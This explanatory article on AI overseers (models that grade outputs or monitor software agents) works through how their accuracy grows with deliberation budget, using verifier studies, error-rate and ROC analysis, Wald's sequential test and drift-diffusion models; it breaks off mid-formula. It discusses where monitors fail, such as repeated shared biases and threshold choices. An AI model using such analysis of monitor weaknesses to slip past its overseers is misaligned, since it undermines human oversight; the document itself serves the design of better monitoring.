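# How an AI Overseer's Accuracy Grows with Deliberation, and How Much Compute to Give It

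## What it means to give an AI overseer more time

An AI overseer is a model that judges whether another system's output or actions are sound. Developers use overseers to grade answers, screen chatbot replies and monitor software agents, because people cannot read everything these systems produce. Each judgement uses compute, and an operator can usually adjust how much the overseer uses on each case.

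A word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics, illustrates what the extra compute can do. Tim replaces a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month with streaming services. Netflix costs 10 dollars, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, less 20% because he buys them as a bundle. A language model priced the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8 dollars, and concluded that Tim saves 42 dollars. It missed that each service in the bundle costs 10 dollars before the discount, so the bundle costs 16 dollars and Tim saves 34. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave this solution to two overseers. One returned only its estimate of the probability that the solution was correct, which was 0.999. The other checked every step in writing, recomputed the price of the bundle and answered "No". Its score, averaged over repeated checks, was 0.0015.

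Zhang and colleagues also trained the two differently, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of time. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) came closer to isolating it by testing the same small models with two limits on how much they could write. One limit was 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for a one-word verdict. The other was 8,192 tokens, which let a model reason before it answered. One model's accuracy on a test of pronoun reference rose from 71.4% to 94.6% with the larger limit, but most of the models did better on mathematical problems with the one-word verdict. Every model was given the reference answer, so judging the mathematical problems may have required little more than comparing two numbers.

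Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. A language model writes one token at a time and runs its whole network for each, so writing more takes more compute. Chain-of-thought reasoning is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and every later token can draw on it. A verdict is the final judgement, such as "Correct" or "Incorrect", and is often based on a score. The simplest verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained is given a solution and asked whether it is correct, and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Their reasoning verifier writes a critique first, and its score is the probability that "Yes" comes next after the critique. The deliberation budget is the compute used to judge one case.

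### Three ways to spend the budget

The most obvious way to give an overseer more time is to let it reason for longer. The operator raises the token limit, or picks a higher reasoning setting where the vendor offers one. All the extra work then goes into a single chain of thought, in which the overseer can correct an earlier mistake or build on it.

An operator can instead ask for the verdict several times and combine the results, by majority vote or by averaging the scores. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores, usually from 32 critiques of the same solution. Repetition helps only if the overseer's output varies between runs, as it does when the model samples its words with some randomness. It doesn't help a verifier that returns only a score, because the score is the same every time. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that the overseer repeats each time it judges the case. *On the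 Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits the error of repeated judgements into a variable part, which shrinks steadily as compute grows, and a bias that remains.

The remaining way to give an overseer more time is to divide the case and check its parts separately. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes outcome verification, which looks only at the final answer, from process verification, which examines the reasoning step by step. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), the evaluator writes a fresh chain of thought for each step of a solution, with the preceding steps as context. Solutions in the paper's main benchmark have 7.56 steps on average, so this uses about as much compute as eight votes on the whole solution, and the step-by-step checks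 performed somewhat better.

The parts may also be criteria, such as whether a program runs and whether it does what the user asked. An operator can save money and time by putting all the criteria into one request, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) warns that this can lower accuracy and recommends one request per criterion where the budget allows.

Combining these methods multiplies the compute they need. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages a score over C criteria and K repetitions, which takes C × K evaluations. With three criteria and sixteen repetitions, one case takes 48 evaluations, each of which can be short or long.

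### What a verdict costs

For anyone who buys model access by the token, Laddha and colleagues give the bill for judging N cases as

cost = N × (input price × prompt length + output price × token budget).

Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token and the prompt, including the work to be judged, is 3,000 tokens long. A call that returns a 10-token verdict then costs as much as 3,050 input tokens. One 8,000-token chain of reasoning costs as much as 43,000, and eight separate 1,000-token chains cost as much as 64,000, because the operator pays for the prompt eight times. Checking steps or criteria separately also means paying full price for the prompt each time, unless the provider discounts text its servers have already processed.

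FLOPs, or floating-point operations, count arithmetic, so they do not depend on prices. Each token takes a fixed amount of compute that depends on the size of the model, plus an amount for attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the text before it. Attention takes more compute as that text grows, so the last tokens of a long chain take more than the first. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the compute needed to check 32 solutions to a competition problem. A verifier that returns only a score needed 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. A verifier that writes a long critique of each solution needed 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about 76 times as much, and about one and a half times what it took to produce the solutions. This ratio overstates the compute added by reasoning because the verifiers differ in size. The scoring verifier has 1.5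 billion parameters and the reasoning one has 32 billion, and compute per token rises roughly in line with parameters. Size alone explains a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of three or four for the critiques.

Waiting time depends mainly on the length of the longest chain, because a model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once but must write its own one after another. An 8,000-token chain takes roughly eight times as long as a 1,000-token chain. Eight 1,000-token chains can run in parallel and, given enough hardware, finish in about the time of one. An overseer that must rule on an agent's action before it goes ahead may therefore have time to reach many verdicts in parallel from short chains, but not to write a long chain.

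*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that return probabilities and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, yet each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

An overseer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of faulty outputs it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it flags. Its detection rate is the share of faulty outputs it flags, which equals one minus the miss rate. How much each kind of error matters in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty.

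Take an invented overseer that judges 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty:

| | Overseer flags | Overseer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 2%, the detection rate 60%, the miss rate 40% and the false alarm rate 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.3%. An overseer that passed everything without looking would be 98% accurate.

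Now let half of the outputs be faulty and keep the overseer's error rates as they are. Accuracy falls to 77.5%, although nothing about the overseer has changed. The meaning of a verdict changes too. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and a for the false alarm rate,

share of passed outputs that are sound = (1 − a)(1 − b) / [(1 − a)(1 − b) + m × b].

The share of passed outputs that are sound is 99.1% when 2% of outputs are faulty and 70.4% when half are. The share of flags that are justified rises from about 20% to 92% between the same two cases. A benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad answers can therefore be a poor guide to how an overseer will perform where faults are rare, unless its makers report the two error rates separately. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports them separately, along with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the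 detection rate and the share of sound outputs that the verifier passes. The invented overseer scores 77.5% on that measure at any base rate, and the one that passes everything scores 50%.

If the overseer gives each output a suspicion score, both error rates depend on the threshold the operator sets for flagging. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the overseer flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the 45-degree line between them, and a better overseer's curve lies further above that line. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one.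 It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The area under the curve can also mislead, because the curves of two models can cross, as *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) points out. Extra reasoning can cause such a crossing. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran safety and hallucination classifiers with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised accuracy and, generally, the area under the curve. But it made one safety classifier worse for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier detected 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, because reasoning had made it almost certain of its mistaken flags.

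Papers differ in which verdict they call "positive". Chegini and colleagues call a flag positive, so their false positive rate is the false alarm rate. In papers that call acceptance positive, the false positive rate is the miss rate.

### Selecting and catching

Many published accuracy figures for overseers come from picking the best of several answers rather than from catching unacceptable outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a generator writes N candidates, the overseer scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The scores only need to put the candidates for one prompt in the right order, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model (the model that does the scoring) by that property alone. An overseer that must catch unacceptable outputs may have only one output to judge, and its scores have to mean the same thing from case to case.

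Suppose an overseer scores a sound answer 0.9 for quality and a faulty one 0.7 on one task, but 0.6 and 0.4 on a harder task. It can always pick the sound answer within a task, but no single threshold works for both tasks, because any threshold low enough to pass the sound answer on the harder task also passes the faulty answer on the easier one. Kwok and colleagues report that sixteen repetitions raised their verifier's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which a successful attempt outscored a failed attempt at the same task, so we can't calculate a miss rate from it.

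The usual training data contribute to the problem. When people only say which of two responses they prefer, a model can learn which responses are better without learning which are good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that adding a constant to all of the model's scores would not contradict any comparison, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. They let labellers reject every response on offer, so a score above zero means that a labeller would rather accept that response than reject them all. Without this option, best-of-N may return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. In their experiments, such failures more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32.

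A system can also select an answer by catching faulty ones, as in rejection sampling, where the generator keeps writing answers until one meets a fixed threshold. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy of the result is the share of passed outputs that are sound, as in the formula above, and that the average number of attempts is one divided by the share of outputs that pass. With the invented overseer, the generator would need an average of 1.06 attempts when 2% of the outputs are faulty and 1.48 when half are.

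### Two budget questions

An operator who knows an overseer's accuracy at 1,000 tokens will want to know how accurate it would be at 2,000 or 20,000, and whether there is a limit it can't exceed at any budget. A few measurements at small budgets may not be enough to tell. Dorner and colleagues studied the related case in which the budget is used to generate more candidate answers, and proved that two verifiers can yield identical accuracy at small budgets but very different accuracy at large ones. A forecast therefore needs some account of how deliberation turns compute into correct verdicts.

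*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between an overseer and the system it oversees in mathematical problem-solving. If each of N candidate solutions gets M written checks, and a check takes about as much compute as a solution, the total is equivalent to generating N × (1 + M) solutions. Compute for 64 solutions then allows 64 unchecked candidates, 32 with one check each, or 16 with three. More candidates raise coverage, the probability that at least one is correct. Coverage limits how often the overseer can select a correct answer, and more checks make it more likely to recognise one if it is there. When the task is to find faults in a single output, generating more candidates isn't an option, and compute given to the overseer could instead go to other ways of making the output safer, such as a more careful first attempt by the overseen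 system.

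## Predicting accuracy from models of evidence accumulation

In the 1940s, statisticians asked how much data a person needs before choosing between two explanations of it. They modeled the decision as a running total of evidence. Psychologists later used the same idea to explain how long people take to make simple choices and how often they get them wrong. If an overseer deliberates in roughly this way, a few short formulas relate its accuracy to its compute budget.

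### Wald's sequential test

Suppose an overseer can run a quick check on an output as often as it likes, and each check flags a faulty output 60% of the time and a sound one 40% of the time. The checks err independently, so a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

The likelihood ratio of a check's result is its probability if the output is faulty, divided by its probability if the output is sound. It is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when the check raises a flag and 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, when it doesn't. The ratios of independent results multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, each flag adds 0.405 to the total and a check without one subtracts 0.405.

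Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, made this total the basis of a stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. Make one observation and add its log likelihood ratio to the total.
3. Decide "faulty" if the total has reached an upper threshold, or "sound" if it has reached a lower one. Otherwise return to step 2.

The operator sets the thresholds from the two error rates that are tolerable:

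upper threshold = ln[(1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate]

lower threshold = ln[miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)]

To see why this works, take an upper threshold of ln B. Any run of results that ends there is at least B times as probable for a faulty output as for a sound one. Adding up the probabilities of all such runs shows that the detection rate is at least B times the false alarm rate. Since the detection rate is at most 1, the false alarm rate can't exceed 1/B. The same argument limits the miss rate at the lower threshold.

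If both tolerated error rates are 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94. The overseer stops when flagged checks outnumber unflagged ones by eight, or the reverse. A lead of eight flagged checks brings the total to 3.24, slightly past the threshold, so the true error rate is 3.8% instead of 5%. The test takes 37 checks on average. A majority vote over a number of checks fixed in advance would need about 80 for the same accuracy.

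Wald worked on the test at Columbia University during the Second World War. According to *Optimizing reward rate in two alternative choice tasks*, by Moehlis, Brown and colleagues, George Barnard developed it independently in Britain, and Alan Turing and his colleagues used it to break the German navy's Enigma code.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose miss rate and false alarm rate are both no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, both when the output is faulty and when it is sound. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, calls this result "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect that another test could save time on sound outputs by taking longer on faulty ones.

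Moehlis and colleagues sketch a proof that assigns a penalty to each observation and to each kind of error. For any Wald test and any base rate, some set of penalties gives that test the lowest average total penalty. A rival test that makes neither kind of error more often therefore can't use fewer observations on average across faulty and sound outputs. This is true at every base rate, however close to 0 or 1, so it also holds for faulty outputs alone and for sound outputs alone.

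The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. It also assumes that this distribution is one of exactly two that the tester knows in advance, and that the rival test finishes in a finite time on average. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, if the first assumption fails, the limits on the error rates still hold as long as the tester computes the likelihood ratio correctly, but the usual formulas for the average number of observations don't.

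### The drift-diffusion model

If the observations become smaller and arrive more often, the total stops moving in visible steps and traces a continuous, jagged path. This is the drift-diffusion model. It has three main quantities:

- The drift rate v is the average net evidence for the correct verdict that arrives in one unit of time. Harder cases have lower drift.
- The noise s is the standard deviation of the evidence that arrives in one unit of time.
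- The boundaries at +a and −a are the amounts of net evidence at which the decision-maker stops. (From here on, a is the boundary and no longer the false alarm rate.)

If x is the total, counted as positive when it favours the correct verdict, then over a very short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW,

where dW is random, with mean zero and variance dt. The total starts at zero when the decision-maker has no initial leaning. Over a time T the drift contributes vT, while the noise typically contributes about s√T in either direction. More time therefore helps because the drift grows faster than the noise.

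The unit of evidence is arbitrary. Doubling v, s and a together has no observable effect, so only ratios such as v/s matter. Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018) explain in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space* how the model relates to Wald's test. The drift rate corresponds to the average log likelihood ratio that each sample adds, and the boundary corresponds to the log likelihood ratio that the decision-maker requires before stopping.

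Mervyn Stone applied Wald's test to data on human choices, and Donald Laming developed a random-walk model of how long such choices take. These early models implied that people take equally long over right and wrong answers, which is often untrue. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff let the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. His model could then produce errors that were slower than correct answers, because trials with low drift are both slower and more often wrong.

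### Accuracy after a fixed time

Suppose the overseer must answer after exactly T units of time and picks whichever verdict the total favours. By then the total has a normal distribution with mean vT and standard deviation s√T. The verdict is correct if the total is above zero, and the mean lies v√T/s standard deviations above zero. Hence

accuracy = Φ(v√T / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%. In this symmetric model the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal, so accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate.

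The formula can forecast accuracy from one measurement. If an overseer is right 75% of the time after 1,000 tokens, its v/s is 0.67 with time measured in thousands of tokens, because Φ(0.67) is 75%. The model then predicts 83% accuracy at 2,000 tokens and 99.9% at 20,000. The last figure may be too high, because predicted accuracy approaches 100% over time for any positive, constant drift, whereas a real overseer may have a lower accuracy ceiling.

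A second measurement tests the forecast. If the model is right, converting each accuracy back into z and plotting it against √T gives a straight line through the origin. Some of the budget may go on work that adds no evidence, such as restating the task. An operator would have to subtract those tokens before applying the formulas, just as psychologists subtract non-decision time, the time a person takes to see the stimulus and press a button.

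### Accuracy when the overseer chooses when to stop

With boundaries, the time varies from case to case. For this process, the log likelihood ratio in favour of a verdict is 2v/s² times the net evidence for it. At the boundary it equals 2va/s². The path is continuous, so it meets the boundary exactly, with no overshoot. If both verdicts were equally likely at the start, the odds that the chosen one is right are exp(2va/s²) to 1. Hence

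error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²)).

The average time follows from a result called Wald's identity. The average total at the moment of stopping equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time. The total ends at +a when the verdict is right and at −a when it is wrong, so its average is a × (1 − 2 × error rate), which is the same as a × tanh(va/s²). Dividing by v gives

mean time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

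The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so when the boundary is distant, the mean time is close to a/v, the time the drift would take to reach the boundary without noise.

Eliminating a from the two formulas gives the average time for a chosen error rate e:

mean time = (s²/2v²) × (1 − 2e) × ln[(1 − e)/e].

The derivation assumes a continuous path, but the formula also works for separate checks if each one adds little evidence. In the earlier example, where each check is right 60% of the time, v/s is about 0.2 per check. At an error rate of 3.8%, the formula gives an average of 36 checks, while the true average is 37.

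### A worked comparison

If v/s is 0.5 with time measured in thousands of tokens, a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, and one of 16,000 tokens gives Φ(2), or 97.7%. A sequential rule reaches the same accuracies with about 2,300 and 7,200 tokens on average.

| Accuracy | Fixed budget (thousands of tokens) | Sequential rule, average (thousands of tokens) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
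| 84.1% | 4.0 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 6.6 | 3.5 | 46% |
| 95% | 10.8 | 5.3 | 51% |
| 97.7% | 16.0 | 7.2 | 55% |
| 99% | 21.6 | 9.0 | 58% |
| 99.9% | 38.2 | 13.8 | 64% |

The sequential rule saves time because the early evidence on some cases happens to point strongly one way, so the overseer can stop. A fixed budget uses as many tokens on those cases as on cases where the evidence is still balanced. At exactly 7,200 tokens per case, the overseer would be 91% accurate. Under the sequential rule, it would be 97.7% accurate with an average of 7,200 tokens per case.

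These are averages, and some cases take much longer. At 97.7% accuracy, the standard deviation of the stopping time is about 4.9 units. Roughly 6% of cases run past the 16 units of the fixed budget, so an overseer that must answer by a deadline can't get the full saving.

### How time, error and difficulty are related

Once accuracy is high, the error rate falls roughly exponentially with time. Under a fixed budget it is approximately proportional to exp(−v²T/2s²), apart from a factor that changes slowly. Under a sequential rule it is approximately exp(−2v²T/s²), where T is the average time. Under either rule, each further tenfold cut in errors therefore takes about as much extra time as the previous one. In the example, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 17 more units of time with a fixed budget and 5 more with the sequential rule.

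Even when errors decline exponentially, each added unit of budget improves accuracy by less than the one before. The first 4 units of a fixed budget raise accuracy by 34 percentage points above guessing, and the next 12 add less than 14 points. Whether those 12 units are worth using depends on how much harm an error would do.

The exponent for the sequential rule is four times as large, so the rule needs only about a quarter of the fixed time when the tolerated error rate is extremely low. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) proved in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that the saving rises steadily with accuracy, from 36% near chance towards a limit of 75%. It approaches that limit very slowly, reaching 70% at an error rate of about 2 in 10 million and 74% at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. For accuracies between 90% and 99.9%, an operator can expect to save between just under half and just under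 two thirds of the fixed time.

Difficulty has a much larger effect than the choice of stopping rule. For a given accuracy, both the fixed time and the average sequential time are proportional to (s/v)², so halving the drift quadruples them. When v/s is 0.25 instead of 0.5, reaching 97.7% takes 64 units with a fixed budget and about 29 on average with a sequential rule. The sequential rule saves the same percentage in both cases, because both times grow by the same factor.

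This law assumes that the operator adjusts the boundary to the difficulty of the case, but an overseer usually doesn't know the difficulty in advance. If it uses the same boundary for every case, it takes longer on harder cases and is less accurate. For example, with the boundary that gives 97.7% accuracy when v/s is 0.5, an overseer takes 11.1 units on average when v/s is 0.25 and is right only 87% of the time. When the evidence has no drift, it takes 14.1 units on average and is no more accurate than chance.

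In such cases, Wald's sequential test can even take longer on average than a test of fixed size. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that this may happen when the truth lies between the test's two hypotheses. In the example, it happens at high accuracy. A boundary designed for 99.9% accuracy at a v/s of 0.5 takes an average of 47.7 units on a case with no drift, against 38.2 for the fixed budget. The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the two hypotheses in the design.

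The saving also changes when the two error rates are unequal, as overseers often need them to be. Suppose an operator tolerates a miss rate of 1% but a false alarm rate of 20%. The sequential rule then flags an output when the likelihood ratio reaches about 5 to 1 in favor of a fault, but passes it only at 80 to 1 in favor of soundness. With a v/s of 0.5, a fixed budget needs 10.0 units, while the sequential rule takes an average of 3.1 units on faulty outputs and 6.4 on sound ones. If nearly all outputs are sound, the saving is about 36%. With the tolerances swapped, sound outputs would take only 3.1 units and the saving would be nearly 70%. An operator who mainly wants to avoid misses therefore saves less, because most of the work goes into clearing sound outputs.

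Doerks and colleagues proved that if the two tolerated error rates are both very small but far apart, the saving on the slower kind of case can become arbitrarily small.

### From evidence to tokens

Treating 1,000 tokens as a unit of time assumes that each further 1,000 tokens of reasoning adds the same amount of net evidence on average, that the errors in one stretch are independent of those in the next, and that the verdict depends on the accumulated total. These are hypotheses, and none of them follows from how a language model works.

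The least plausible assumption is that errors are independent. An overseer that misreads a condition early in a chain of thought will often reason from the misreading from then on. If each mistake affects only the next few hundred tokens, the noise s is larger, but the formulas keep their form over long chains. A mistake that affects the whole chain doesn't average out, so the formulas overestimate accuracy.

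The drift may not be constant either. A model might restate the task for its first few hundred tokens, find the decisive flaw in a single step, and use the remaining tokens to confirm it. Accuracy would then rise sharply at that step and level off. An operator who fitted v/s to budgets around the rise would badly overestimate the value of further tokens.

Which formula could apply depends on how the operator controls the budget. The fixed-time formula suits an overseer that always uses its full token limit. A reasoning model that stops on its own is closer to free stopping, although the operator can't see its running total or set the boundary directly. Many systems combine the two, because the model stops on its own unless it reaches the token limit first. Fitting either formula to such a system can give a misleading drift rate.

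Repeated verdicts fit these models more naturally. Each verdict is one unit of time, and the operator can see the running total by counting votes. Separate runs are independent given the case and the model. However, their total measures which verdict the overseer tends to give, and on some cases that verdict is wrong. The drift is then negative, and more votes make the wrong answer more certain, because averaging doesn't remove an error that the runs share.

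### What instructions change in people

Asking an overseer to be more careful, or picking a higher reasoning setting, may change only the boundary in the evidence accumulation model, or it may change the drift rate too. If only the boundary changes, an operator can use a drift rate measured at one setting to predict accuracy at another; otherwise, the operator has to measure the drift rate again at each setting. Psychologists have studied the same question in people by telling them to answer quickly or accurately.

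Thomas, Scerif and colleagues (2026), in *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, tested 100 children aged 6 to 14, half of them autistic. The children judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, once when told to be fast and once when told to be accurate. When asked for accuracy, both autistic and non-autistic children required more evidence before answering and had longer non-decision times. The data were about 14 times as likely if the drift rate was the same under both instructions as if it differed.

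*Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) reached a different result with a wider range of time pressure. Its 20 participants each made 5,000 judgements about the tilt of a pattern, under five settings from extremely fast to extremely slow. When every quantity in the model could vary between settings, the drift changed slightly more than the boundary (by 2.89 versus 2.45 standard deviations between the second-fastest and slowest settings). A version in which only the boundary changed with time pressure failed to reproduce the observed pattern of response times.

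Differences in how extreme the time pressure is and how practised the participants are may explain part of the disagreement. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, instructions to be accurate widened the boundaries throughout several training sessions but raised the drift only at the beginning of training. *Vision for the blind* lists several other studies in which people under time pressure had lower estimated drift, and points out that the model has no natural explanation for this, since demanding less evidence shouldn't make the evidence worse.

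One proposed explanation is that the drift changes during a single decision. If good evidence takes time to arrive, people who answer early will have a lower average drift, even though the instructions haven't changed how they process what they see. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* reports that a model with drift and noise that vary over time fit one of the disputed data sets well. Similarly, an overseer that uses its first few hundred tokens to set out the problem could have a lower estimated drift under a tight token limit.

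On balance, this evidence shows that the boundary moves reliably and the drift sometimes moves too. Nearly all of it comes from judgements about dots and patterns that take about a second, a very different task from checking a proof. *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2024) also examined a slower task, in which 55 people watched reports of two share prices rising or falling and chose when to stop and pick the better share. People still traded speed against accuracy, but the standard drift-diffusion model performed poorly. Duggins and Eliasmith were comparing it with their own more complex model, which had an extra step for deciding whether to weigh the evidence for each share separately or against the other. Their result is a reason to test the formulas on an overseer's own accuracy curve before using them to set a budget.

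## Estimating where extra deliberation stops helping

The simple drift-diffusion model, with constant drift, predicts that accuracy approaches 100% as the budget grows. Three changes to its assumptions lower that limit, and they differ in how quickly accuracy levels off.

### When the evidence points the wrong way

*A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) lets the drift vary from case to case according to a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation η. Some cases then have strong evidence, others have weak evidence, and a few have negative drift, so that more time favours the wrong verdict. A faulty proof whose error resembles a standard technique might have negative drift.

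Over a time T, a case with drift v adds vT to the total. Across cases, that contribution has mean μT and standard deviation ηT. The noise adds a variance of s²T, as before. The total is therefore normal with mean μT and variance η²T² + s²T, and the verdict is right when the total is above zero. Hence

accuracy = Φ(μT / √(η²T² + s²T)) = Φ(μ√T / √(s² + η²T)).

When T is small, s² dominates the denominator and the result is close to that of the simple formula. When T is large, η²T dominates, √T cancels, and accuracy approaches Φ(μ/η), the share of cases with positive drift. With μ/s at 0.5 and η/s at 0.25, accuracy is 92.1% after 16 units and 96.3% after 64. The ceiling is 97.7%, so going beyond 64 units can add at most 1.4 percentage points.

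A sequential rule has the same accuracy ceiling, but it still saves time. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues point out in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that the rule's accuracy has no closed-form expression when drift varies, but it can be computed by averaging numerically over the possible drifts. The boundary that gave 97.7% accuracy with constant drift gives 92.7% with varying drift, after 7.8 units on average. A fixed budget of 16 units is slightly less accurate.

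Differences in difficulty alone don't create a ceiling on accuracy. *Fitting a drift-diffusion Item Response Theory model to complex cognition response times* (Malaiya) models drift as a person's ability divided by an item's difficulty. If ability is positive, a harder item brings the drift closer to zero but never below it, so accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly. The ceiling comes from cases with negative drift, where accuracy falls towards zero, and from any with zero drift, where it stays at 50%. To raise the ceiling, an operator has to change the evidence on those cases, perhaps with a better model or a tool that runs the code.

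Ratcliff tested the resulting curve on an experiment by A. V. Reed, in which people memorised one, two or four letters and then saw a single letter. A signal between 7 and 4,104 milliseconds later told them to answer at once whether the letter was in the set. Ratcliff measured performance by d′, the distance between the average totals for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. His formula is

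d′ = maximum d′ / √(1 + s²/(η²T)).

When the two error rates are equal, d′ is twice the z in Φ(z), so this is the accuracy formula above in another form. Ratcliff set the maximum d′ for one-letter sets at 3.2, which corresponds to about 94.5% accuracy. He had already fixed s and η while fitting other experiments, so he could not adjust the curve's shape, but the curve still matched the data well. With his values, d′ reaches 71% of its maximum after about 0.2 seconds of accumulation.

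An overseer's d′ also determines its detection rate at a chosen false alarm rate. In the example with a ceiling of 97.7%, the maximum d′ is 4. If the operator sets the flagging threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%, the overseer detects 69% of faulty outputs after 16 units, 89% after 64, and at most 95% however long it deliberates. Between 16 and 64 units, this detection rate rises by 20 points while accuracy at the neutral threshold rises by only 4, so an operator who looked only at accuracy might stop too early.

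### When evidence fades

The simple model also assumes that the decision-maker keeps all the evidence it has gathered. In the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, the total leaks away at a rate k:

dx = (v − kx) dt + s dW.

An overseer might behave like this if findings from early in a long chain of thought had less and less influence on its verdict. The average total rises until the loss balances the new evidence, at v/k. The standard deviation settles at s/√(2k). Dividing the first by the second gives the limiting signal-to-noise ratio, (v/s)√(2/k), and the accuracy ceiling is Φ of that number. After a finite time T,

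accuracy = Φ((v/s) × √((2/k) × tanh(kT/2))).

A leaky overseer with unlimited time is as accurate as a leak-free one that stops after 2/k units of time, where k is the leak rate. Moehlis and colleagues proved that, for any fixed time, accuracy is highest with no leak.

If k is 0.125, half of any piece of evidence is lost after 5.5 units. With v/s at 0.5, the ceiling is again 97.7%, but accuracy reaches it much sooner than when drift varies.

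| Units of time | Constant drift, no leak | Variable drift (η/s = 0.25) | Constant drift, leak (k = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 96.0% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The remaining gap shrinks exponentially with T if there is a leak, but roughly in proportion to 1/T if the drift varies. With variable drift, doubling the budget therefore closes about half of the remaining gap, even when the budget is already large.

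A negative k makes the total reinforce itself, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence, as in an overseer that commits too soon to its first impression. The accuracy formula gives the same result for k and −k, so an operator can't tell from an accuracy curve whether an overseer gives early evidence too little weight or too much. To investigate, the operator could move the same flaw from the beginning of an output to the end and compare the detection rates.

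These ceilings apply to fixed budgets. A leaky overseer that deliberates until its accumulated evidence reaches a boundary can in principle become more accurate if the boundary is widened, because it then waits for an unusually strong run of evidence. But the average wait grows faster than exponentially as the boundary widens.

Moehlis and colleagues also studied a total that can't go beyond a fixed limit in either direction, as might happen because neurons can't fire arbitrarily fast. Once the total is at a limit, further evidence for the same verdict is lost, but evidence against it still counts. If the limits are at ±L, the error rate never falls below 1/(1 + exp(2vL/s²)). A decision-maker that stops as soon as it reaches either limit has this same error rate, so spending more time after that point doesn't lower it.

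### When a review overturns a right answer

An overseer can also spend its budget on rounds of review, reconsidering its latest verdict each time. A round may correct a wrong verdict, but it may also overturn a right one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out how accuracy changes when a language model repeatedly revises its own answers. Their theory uses two probabilities:

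- CL, the confidence level, is the probability that a right answer is still right after a round.
- CS, the critique score, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right.

After round t, the right answers are those that were right and survived plus those that were wrong and got corrected:

Acc_t = CL × Acc_(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc_(t−1)).

Accuracy stops changing when a round overturns as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. Setting Acc_t equal to Acc_(t−1) gives that level, which Yang and colleagues write as Upp:

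Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

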